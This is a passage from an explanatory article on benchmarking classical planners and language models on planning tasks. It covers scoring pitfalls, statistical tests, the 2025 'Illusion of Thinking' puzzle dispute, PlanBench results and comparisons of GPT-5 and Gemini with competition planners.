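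Seipp found a more serious case in the Sparkle Planning Challenge of 2019, which rated each planner by how much worse a combination of all the entrants did without it. Suppose planner A solves one task and planner B solves the other 99. If C, a near-copy of B, also enters, removing either B or C barely weakens the combination, so A wins.

### Domains with unequal numbers of instances

In Moraru and Edelkamp's comparison, Scorpion beat Complementary2 on total coverage but lost on the average over domains, because a total gives the most weight to the largest domains. The distortion can be much larger. Suppose one domain has 200 instances and another has ten. Planner A solves 110 in the first and two in the second, while planner B solves 100 and eight. A leads by 112 to 108 in total, but its average success rate over the two domains is 37.5%, compared with 65% for B.

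Scorpion owed its lead to the domains from before 2011, where it solved 785 instances and Complementary2 solved 686. Some of those domains have a very large number of instances. Complementary2 was ahead on the 2011, 2014 and 2018 sets, where most domains have 20. Moraru and Edelkamp note that averaging over domains would also let organisers add instances wherever planners tie, without giving those domains more weight.

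### A statistical test for two planners

Neither a total nor an average shows whether a gap between two planners could be due to chance. Hill, Wissow and Ruml, in *Comparing Planners*, found that no test for this was in common use, even within one domain, and examined several standard tests.

The sign test counts how often each planner is faster. Suppose planner A takes 1, 2 and 3 seconds on three instances and planner B takes 0.5, 1.9 and 3,000. The sign test favours B because it was faster twice, even though its time is growing far more quickly than A's. The paired t-test uses the size of the differences, but it assumes that they follow a bell curve and cannot handle runs that hit the time limit.

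McNemar's test uses only instances that one planner solves and the other does not. Hill and colleagues compared two versions of a greedy search on 150 instances. Both versions solved 67 of them and neither solved 80, so the test would have used only the remaining three.

Their own method, Bootstrapped Exponential Estimates (BEE), starts from the assumption that a planner's solving time grows exponentially with the size n of the instance:

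T(n) = m × 2^(kn)

Here m sets the overall speed and k sets how quickly the time grows. Suppose planner A has m = 0.1 seconds and k = 0.5, so its time doubles with every two extra objects. Planner B has m = 1 second and k = 0.25, so its time doubles with every four. At 10 objects, A takes 3.2 seconds and B takes 5.7. At 20 objects, A takes 102 seconds and B takes 32. Under BEE, B is the better planner, because the planner with the smaller k is faster on all sufficiently large instances.

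To measure the uncertainty, BEE works in four steps:

1. Fit the curve to each planner's measured times.
2. Measure how far the actual times scatter around the curve.
3. Simulate many new sets of times with the same curve and scatter, and fit a new curve to each.
4. Report how often one planner's k is smaller than the other's.

Hill and colleagues tried this on Gripper with three versions of a greedy search. All three solved every instance within two minutes, so they tied on coverage. BEE gave a probability of 88% to 89% that each of two versions scales better than the third, and about 50% that either of those two scales better than the other.

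The method is at an early stage. It handles one domain at a time and a single size parameter, and the measured times grew somewhat more slowly than the exponential curve it assumes. On Scanalyzer, BEE's confidence in one comparison reached 100% after only four instances. Four points are little evidence that the curve has the right shape, so that confidence depends largely on the assumption of exponential growth.

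For language models, a correct answer often matters more than solving time, so McNemar's test is more useful. Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 problems once, and model A solves 12 that B misses while B solves four that A misses. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so A's eight-problem lead is only weak evidence that it is better.

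### Guidelines for testing new planners

Katz and colleagues wrote their position paper because they saw researchers who build planners from language models repeating mistakes that the planning community had already made and corrected. Their main recommendations are:

- Pair any solver that can return wrong plans with a sound validator, one that accepts only valid plans, and keep the two separate. Anyone who publishes a new domain without an existing validator should supply one.
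- Compare solvers that do the same job, and say how each was configured. "Fast Downward" is not enough, because that system can run as an optimal, satisficing or agile planner.
- State the hardware, the time and memory limits, the number of calls to a language model and every tool involved.
- Use many domains, with instances of increasing difficulty. In the usual Game of 24 dataset, every problem has the same size.
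- Avoid introducing a new method and testing it only on a new dataset from the same team, because the two may suit each other.

A badly chosen baseline can make a new method look much better than it is. The search algorithm A* finds a cheapest plan if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, but it spends most of its effort showing that nothing cheaper exists. If a language model only has to find some valid plan, beating A* on speed or search effort proves little. Corrêa and colleagues avoided this by comparing language models with LAMA, a planner built to find good plans without having to prove them optimal. For Sudoku, where the order of the steps does not matter, Katz and colleagues recommend solvers for logical constraints as the baseline instead of planners.

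The last guideline is harder to follow because new domains are the main protection against memorisation. A team with a new method and a new dataset can also test the method on established domains and run established solvers on the new dataset.

### Attempts, limits and tools for language models

A language model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. If a validator checks the attempts, it is legitimate to count the problem as solved when any of them succeeds, much as a planner can try many routes during its half hour. But that score measures the model, the validator and the five attempts together, so a tester should not compare it with another model's score from a single attempt.

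An output limit works like a planner's time limit, except that it can be too short for any correct answer to fit. This became a point of dispute over a Tower of Hanoi test in 2025. Before running a test, a tester can check that a known valid plan for each instance fits within the limit, with room left for reasoning. Answers that the limit cut off should be counted separately.

Tool access changes what the test measures. A model that can run code may write a search program or download the LAMA planner. That is a good way to get a plan for a delivery company, but it is weak evidence that the model can work out the plan itself.

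### Cost per solved task

A competition can run every planner on the same hardware, but a tester usually cannot do this with a company's language model, so money is the most practical common measure. Cost per solved task is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. If a model attempts 100 tasks once each at $0.20 per attempt and solves 40, it costs $20 / 40 = $0.50 per solved task.

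On its own, cost per solved task favours models that solve only easy tasks. Suppose model A spends $10 and solves 50 easy tasks, and model B spends $40 and solves the same 50 plus 30 harder ones. A costs $0.20 per solved task and B costs $0.50, but A solves none of the harder tasks. Reporting cost and coverage at each level of difficulty avoids this problem. Testers should also publish the token counts and the date, because prices change.

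### Why a language model is a poor judge of plans

Some benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, but Katz and colleagues doubt that this is reliable for planning. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low score. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 hard problems, and the judge misclassifies 5% of valid plans and 5% of invalid ones. On average, it accepts 9.5 of the 10 valid plans and 4.5 of the 90 invalid ones. The reported score is then 14% instead of 10%, and about a third of the accepted plans are invalid.

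A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In an example from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024), a model reviewed an invalid plan in Mystery Blocksworld and incorrectly marked the first action as the error, claiming that the block to be lifted was not clear. A sound checker found the first error in the third action, which picked up a different block that was not clear. A solver that relied on the model's review would have changed a step that worked. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a validator makes none and takes very little compute.

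Researchers also make mistakes in material they prepare carefully. A sample training prompt by Verma and colleagues explains why a plan is invalid and then gives a "correct sequence" for three blocks on the table: pick up a, stack a on b, pick up b, stack b on c. This sequence also fails, because the hand cannot pick up b while a is on top of it. VAL would have rejected it at the third step.

A language model can still translate answers such as "move the red block onto the blue one" into PDDL actions for VAL to check. The model may silently correct a faulty plan while translating it, so the tester should keep the original answers and compare a sample of them with the translations by hand.

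## The 2025 dispute over puzzle size and reasoning collapse

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on puzzles of adjustable size. The paper reported that even models trained to reason at length suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" once the puzzles grew past a certain size, and suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers. Critics soon replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers too long for the models to write out.

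The test used four puzzles. The last column of the table is approximate, because the point of collapse differed between models.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line, moving only forward | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
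| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks among three stacks | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks at the latest |

Shojaee and colleagues mostly compared models that write out long reasoning before answering with models that do not. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 against V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model answered 25 times at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program replayed every answer, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

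On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to a certain size, and then wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference.

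### Output limits on the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke. It credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and The Decoder reported that Lawsen had not meant it as a serious rebuttal. The first version contained mathematical errors, which critics including the psychologist Gary Marcus quickly pointed out, but some of its objections were sound.

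One objection was that solutions to the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models to write out. A move in the required format takes about 10 tokens, so 12 discs need 4,095 moves and about 41,000 tokens. Thirteen discs need about 82,000 tokens, over the limit for Claude and the DeepSeek models, and 15 need about 328,000, more than any tested model could write. Shojaee and colleagues later removed everything above 12 discs.

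The limit does not explain a collapse at 8 discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded this in the revised version and argued instead that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan repeated the experiment in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* and saw similar behavior from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From 9 discs on, it stated that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through it. This would explain why the models used fewer tokens on larger puzzles.

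Shojaee and colleagues answered that the errors came long before any output limit. In the 10-disc Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Two follow-ups suggest that output limits were not the main cause of the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the puzzle and found that no answer was cut off. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at about 8 discs and above, in ten trials per size. This design avoids long answers, but solving 8 discs still takes at least 255 moves without a mistake.

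### How small errors add up

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but hardly any decisions. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always going around the three pegs in the same direction. The number of discs determines that direction. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc.

Suppose a model gets each move wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer with n discs is then

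P(n) = (1 − e)^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Discs | Moves | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81%, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 4%. To solve the 10-disc puzzle half the time, a model can make only about one error per 1,500 moves. Plotted against the number of discs, these scores seem to collapse suddenly, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

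The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) expected accuracy to decline gradually with puzzle size if a model was really reasoning algorithmically, and abruptly if it was pattern matching. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which is the one above, gives an abrupt decline for any solver that makes occasional slips. They also define the collapse point as the size where accuracy falls fastest, so every falling curve has one.

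A constant error rate does not fit the results well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake at about move 100 of the 10-disc puzzle, which suggests an error rate of around 1% per move. At that rate it would solve the 5-disc puzzle only 73% of the time, but it solved it almost every time. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs, even though it had got past move 100 with 10. Chan's observation is one possible explanation, since a model that gives up on working through the puzzle will make more mistakes per move.

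Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed another explanation. They asked three models for the first c moves of a 10-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with the discs relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt included an exact rule for which disc to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100, for example, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

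Their explanation is that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant parts of the text, that this error grows with the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the error passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can point. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% at 100 moves.

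| Moves | Constant error rate | Growing error (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

The second curve stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops, much as Claude's results did. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fitted most of their eight tasks well, though it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit shows that a collapse can come from accumulated noise in a model that has the correct method, but it does not prove that this mechanism is the right one.

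Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out chance errors by running DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, where the model always outputs the most probable token. It still failed at 8 discs. This rules out random draws as the cause, but not a noisy calculation that gives a wrong token the highest probability.

### A short puzzle with few legal moves

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent, in the boat or on either bank, unless the actor's own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat that holds two, the shortest solution has 11 crossings. For each crossing in one such solution, the table shows how many ways there are to fill the boat, how many of those are legal, and how many still allow a finish in 11.

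| Crossing | In the boat | Ways to fill it | Legal | Still on course for 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actors 1 and 2 | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 (back) | Actor 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Actors 1 and 3 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 (back) | Actor 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Agents 2 and 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 (back) | Actor 2 and agent 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | Agents 1 and 2 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 (back) | Actor 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | Actors 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
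| 10 (back) | Actor 1 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | Actors 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The middle is the hard part because two people have to go back at crossing 6, which looks like a step in the wrong direction, and most other ways to fill the boat break the rule.

A model that fails the 11-move River Crossing puzzle more than half the time has an average error rate above 6% per move. Models solved the 127-move Tower of Hanoi more than half the time, which implies a rate below 0.6%. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to which puzzle is harder. Shojaee and colleagues noticed this contrast and suggested that River Crossing examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web. This may partly explain it, but the two puzzles also differ in how much the solver has to decide, and the test cannot separate these explanations.

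Lawsen and Chan both pointed out that the original test's puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people. The models scored zero on those puzzles whatever they answered. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and argued that their conclusion stood, since most models had already failed with three pairs.

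Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle that the earlier models had failed, and it reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hardest versions were four and five pairs with a boat for three, just short of the point where the puzzle becomes unsolvable. This resembles the peak in difficulty that researchers found in random planning problems.

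The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because with a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Actors always stay with their own agents, so the rule never matters, and the solution repeats the same two steps for 197 crossings.

### Answers in the form of a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can work through a problem. They have a point, because the recursive solution is a standard textbook exercise. But the result shows that a wrong list of moves is not evidence that a model lacks the method.

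The remaining disagreement is over what should count as reasoning. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, accepted that people also struggle with long puzzles, but argued that we expect machines to do better, as calculators do. Chan answered that few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and that a sensible person would write a program instead. The right test depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or about a system that can run code.

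### Which competition practices would have helped

The planning competitions had met most of these faults before.

| Fault in the 2025 test | Competition practice | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| River Crossing puzzles with no solution | Run a solver on every instance | Six pairs have at most 8,192 arrangements, so a program can check them all almost instantly |
| Answers longer than the output limit | Check that a known plan fits the limits | Thirteen discs do not fit in 64,000 tokens |
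| Size treated as difficulty | Vary plan length and the number of choices separately | 127 moves can be easier than 11 |
| One fixed start and goal for each size | Draw several instances per size | Whether models that solved the one Blocks World problem of a given size could solve others |
| Broad conclusions from four puzzles | Use many varied domains | Collapse points differ greatly even among four |
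| No ordinary solver for comparison | Include a baseline planner | Exhaustive search easily solves 12 discs, which have 531,441 arrangements |
| Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest moves, but the checker accepted any solution | State whether any plan or only a shortest one counts | Models may have spent effort on a harder problem than the one being graded |

The algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied for Checker Jumping was also a poor test of following instructions, because it is a general trial-and-error search that leaves the model to find the solution. Checkers cannot move backward, so a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. With two checkers of each colour, sliding both red ones forward leaves no legal move. *LEAD* (2026) describes a better design, in which the prompt contains the winning strategy and the model writes down the position after every move. A tester can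 then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the board.

### What still holds

The reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps, even when given the rule. This finding held up best. Raju and Netrapalli confirmed it under different conditions, as did Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. The early failures on River Crossing were also real, since the three-pair puzzle is solvable and short, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's success shows that not all reasoning models failed.

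The claim about fundamental barriers to reasoning does not follow. Shortly after the dispute, reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), so their skill at writing out Tower of Hanoi moves was evidently a poor guide to their mathematical ability.

Later models still have limits on puzzles of this kind. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy was high at small sizes and often fell by more than 50% past a threshold that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Stronger models have come out since, so these thresholds describe the models of early 2026.

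## How well language models solve PDDL tasks

The puzzles in the 2025 dispute had one fixed start and goal per size and no planner for comparison. Researchers have given language models PDDL problems since 2022, usually with many instances per domain and a planner as a baseline. Models from 2023 solved few problems with more than a handful of steps. By 2026, the best model solved more tasks than the winners of the latest classical competition.

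### PlanBench and GPT-4

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early test. Its team included Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who became the leading sceptic about planning by language models. A program generates instances, a planner supplies reference plans, and a template turns the PDDL into English. After the model answers, the template turns its plan back into PDDL actions, which the validator VAL checks. The test asks for valid plans, optimal plans, and answers to six simpler kinds of question, such as what state a given plan leads to.

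The standard test set has 600 Blocksworld instances with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans take 2 to 16 steps. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, and GPT-4 did best. The table shows how many instances GPT-4 solved given prompts in English and in PDDL, with and without a solved example.

| Test set | English, one example | English, no example | PDDL, one example | PDDL, no example |
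|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600) | 206 | 210 | 75 | 106 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words (600) | 26 | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| Logistics (200) | 28 | 15 | 28 | 11 |

When the prompt included an example, GPT-4 solved nearly three times as many Blocksworld instances in English as in PDDL, so the prompt format alone could have changed a reader's impression of the model. Showing GPT-4 how to write down the state after each step barely helped on Blocksworld, where it solved 214 instances, but doubled its score on Mystery Blocksworld to 54. Training the older GPT-3 on 1,000 other Blocksworld instances raised its score from 6 to 122 out of 600. People did much better on Blocksworld than any of the models.

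The models' faulty plans were still useful. The planner LPG, which repairs flawed plans, needed fewer search steps when it started from a language model's plan than from an empty or random one. Sending VAL's error messages back to the model also led to more correct plans. Kambhampati and his co-authors use the term LLM-Modulo for systems in which a language model proposes plans and a reliable program checks them.

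### OpenAI's o1

By September 2024, the best ordinary language model on the standard set was Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 62.6%. None of the ten models compared reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) then tested o1-preview, a large reasoning model (LRM) that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added results for Logistics.

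| Test set | Instances | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same with misleading words | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same with random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics with random strings | 200 | 52% |

PlanBench's standard set had become too easy for o1-preview, but a set of 110 slightly larger instances was still hard. These needed 20 to 40 steps, and o1-preview mostly solved those that needed fewer than 28.

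Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview could recognize unsolvable problems. They added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 small Blocksworld instances. The model labeled 27 of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, it identified only 16 of 100 unsolvable problems and wrongly labeled 11.5% of the solvable ones unsolvable.

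Running o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 instances, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard instances on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

### Nine models on old competition problems

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 published problems from five competition domains. OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, each solving 63.4%. Fast Downward solved all but two problems with a ten-minute limit.

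The models did well at stacking blocks and running lifts but badly on Barman and Tidybot. In Barman, a robot bartender that can hold only one object at a time has to fill clean, empty glasses. In Tidybot, robots tidy a house where objects block their reach. Even models without long reasoning did well on the lift problems, which have been public since 2000, so Goebel and Zips suspected that the training data included them. They concluded that language models still struggle when a task requires careful tracking of resources and constraints.

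### The test by Corrêa and colleagues

Corrêa and colleagues removed several of these doubts. They published their first results in November 2025 and a revised version in 2026, which added Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test worked as follows:

- **Tasks:** 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, generated with the same parameter ranges as the hidden test of the 2023 learning track. Blocksworld tasks had 5 to 477 blocks, Miconic tasks had up to 470 lift passengers, and Sokoban tasks had up to 78 boxes.
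- **Prompt:** the domain and task files, a solved example from each of two other domains (Gripper and Logistics), and a short checklist of common mistakes.
- **Limits:** one attempt per task, no tools, and the longest output that each provider allowed by default.
- **Comparison:** three planners, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. VAL checked the models' plans.

The researchers also ran every task with random strings in place of all names. This makes no difference to the planners.

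| Solver | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (baseline planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (2023 agile winner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 satisficing winner) | 234 | 234 |

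OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 four months later. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the increase from 20 to 205 solved tasks mainly to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

The ranking at the top is less certain than the trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could disappear with a different choice of domains. Each model had only one attempt per task, so gaps of a few tasks may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks when random strings replaced the names, but only 35 with the original names.

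### Why some domains suit language models

Totals hide large differences between domains. Language models are far ahead of the baseline planner in two domains and far behind in another.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 33 | 38 | 41 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 10 | 15 | 14 |
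| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 9 | 14 | 11 |

In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. A heuristic that ignores what actions undo treats the first spanner as reusable, so it doesn't guide a planner to pick up a second. When the worker runs out of spanners, they cannot go back for more. A solver that reads the rules can avoid this by picking up every spanner on the way, and the same few actions then repeat however many nuts there are.

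A routine also works well in Childsnack, since each child needs a sandwich made, put on a tray and served. The only complication is that the gluten-free ingredients must go to the children who need them. Planners lose time on the many interchangeable portions and sandwiches, much as they do on the balls in Gripper.

Sokoban has no such routine. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so a solver has to plan ahead for almost every push. Sokoban is hard for the planners too, and none solved more than 22 tasks.

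Rovers is more puzzling because its goals can be achieved one at a time, which should suit a language model. But each vehicle has its own map, equipment and cameras, which the task file describes in a long list of separate facts. Planners look up such facts without error. A language model probably does poorly because it has to find many different routes in that list, and one illegal move makes the whole plan invalid.

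Plan length alone does not explain the failures. LAMA's longest plan was 1,194 steps in Rovers and 1,438 in Miconic, yet GPT-5 solved 35 Miconic tasks and only 14 Rovers tasks. One of GPT-5's valid Miconic plans had 1,729 steps. Carrying passengers by lift in Miconic takes many steps, but the solver can repeat one simple procedure for each passenger.

### Disguised domains that the model recognised

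Google's models show some of their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the domains despite the random strings. It regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for instance from actions that described pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

| Domains | Solved with original names (of 180) | Solved with random strings (of 180) |
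|---|---|---|
| The four it recognised | 104 | 97 |
| The four it did not recognise | 141 | 134 |

The model's score fell by seven tasks in each group. If its success on disguised tasks had depended on recognising the domain, the score should have fallen much further in the second group. The comparison is rough, with only four domains per group, but it makes recall an unlikely explanation for most of the score. The model used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

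Language models need far more computing power for these tasks than classical planners, which run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GB of graphics memory to run.

### Are the plans as short as possible?

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro also finds the shortest one. (They work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.) They generated Blocksworld problems in which the blocks that the goal mentions lie buried in tall towers. If each tower contains at most one such block, the shortest plan has

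2 × (total number of blocks lying on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions. In one instance, the goal was to put block b3 on block b16. Seven blocks lay on b3 and three on b16, so the shortest plan had 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

| What grows from one instance to the next | Instances | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Of these, with a shortest plan | Solved by LAMA in 60 seconds |
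|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 174 | 61 | 43 | 24 |

The article's summary describes the model as following the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". That is fair for the first and third rows among the instances the model solved, but it solved only 35% of the whole set. The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for the second and fourth rows, while the detailed results list 14 of 43 and 18 of 50 solved.

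Finding the shortest plan in the first three rows requires no search. A solver only has to clear the blocks on top of each goal block and then build the goal tower. Finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is hard when blocks obstruct each other in a cycle, which doesn't happen in these instances. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, which makes the order of the moves matter, 5 of 18 solved instances had a shortest plan, down from 9 of 14. The longer plans were typically 25% to 35% over the minimum.

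The researchers also rewrote each instance as a puzzle about an abstract graph, in which nodes replace blocks, a root replaces the table and detaching a node replaces unstacking a block. Gemini 3 Pro solved about as many instances in this form, for example 14 compared with 13 in the first row and 14 compared with 16 in the third. This supports the finding that the best models no longer need the familiar story about blocks.

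When the model succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, regardless of the type of problem. A solver that searched through alternatives would usually need more tokens per step as the problems grew, so the constant rate suggests that the model followed a fixed procedure. The published summaries of its reasoning also indicate this. Many of the failures came at the highest token counts, so the model may have run out of tokens while its procedure was still working.

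### Two separate planning abilities

A single planning score may combine skills that improve at different rates. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such skills with ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about PDDL problems in 13 domains. Some questions ask which actions are legal now, what state an action leads to, or whether a plan works. Others ask whether a fact can ever become true, or ask for a landmark, a fact that every valid plan must make true at some point.

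They tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest assumes a single ability θ and gives each question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is then σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The version that fitted best has two abilities:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The two factors are multiplied, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a language model is 2 points above a question's difficulty on the first ability and 2 points below it on the second. Its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. Adding another 2 points to the first ability raises that chance only to 12%.

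Larger models and longer reasoning improved one ability, which covered legal actions, next states and checking plans, but hardly changed the other, which covered reachable facts and landmarks. The hardest type of question was about which actions can ever become legal. The models answered less than 3% of these correctly when they had to produce the answer themselves, but about 63% in a yes-or-no version.

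The evidence for a second ability is real but modest. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability version. An experiment by Huang and colleagues strengthened it. Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of the questions about reachable facts correctly without help, and 70.0% when given a complete list of what was reachable. A false list lowered its score, and filler text of the same length made no difference. The model could evidently use such a list but had trouble producing one.

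These were small models answering questions, so the study does not contradict Gemini 3.1 Pro's high scores. A solver can write a valid delivery plan without knowing everything else the trucks could do. Knowing what is reachable matters more for showing that a goal is impossible, which o1-preview did badly. Nobody knows whether the ability to tell what is reachable also stays flat in the largest commercial models, because Huang and colleagues did not test them.

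### Why studies from the same year disagree

In 2025, Goebel and Zips concluded that language models could not replace planners, but a few months later Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 performed about as well as the planner LAMA. In 2026, two studies reported that Gemini planned well, while Debnath and colleagues wrote that language models perform poorly on classical planning. Yet in three of these studies, the best model solved about two thirds of the test problems.

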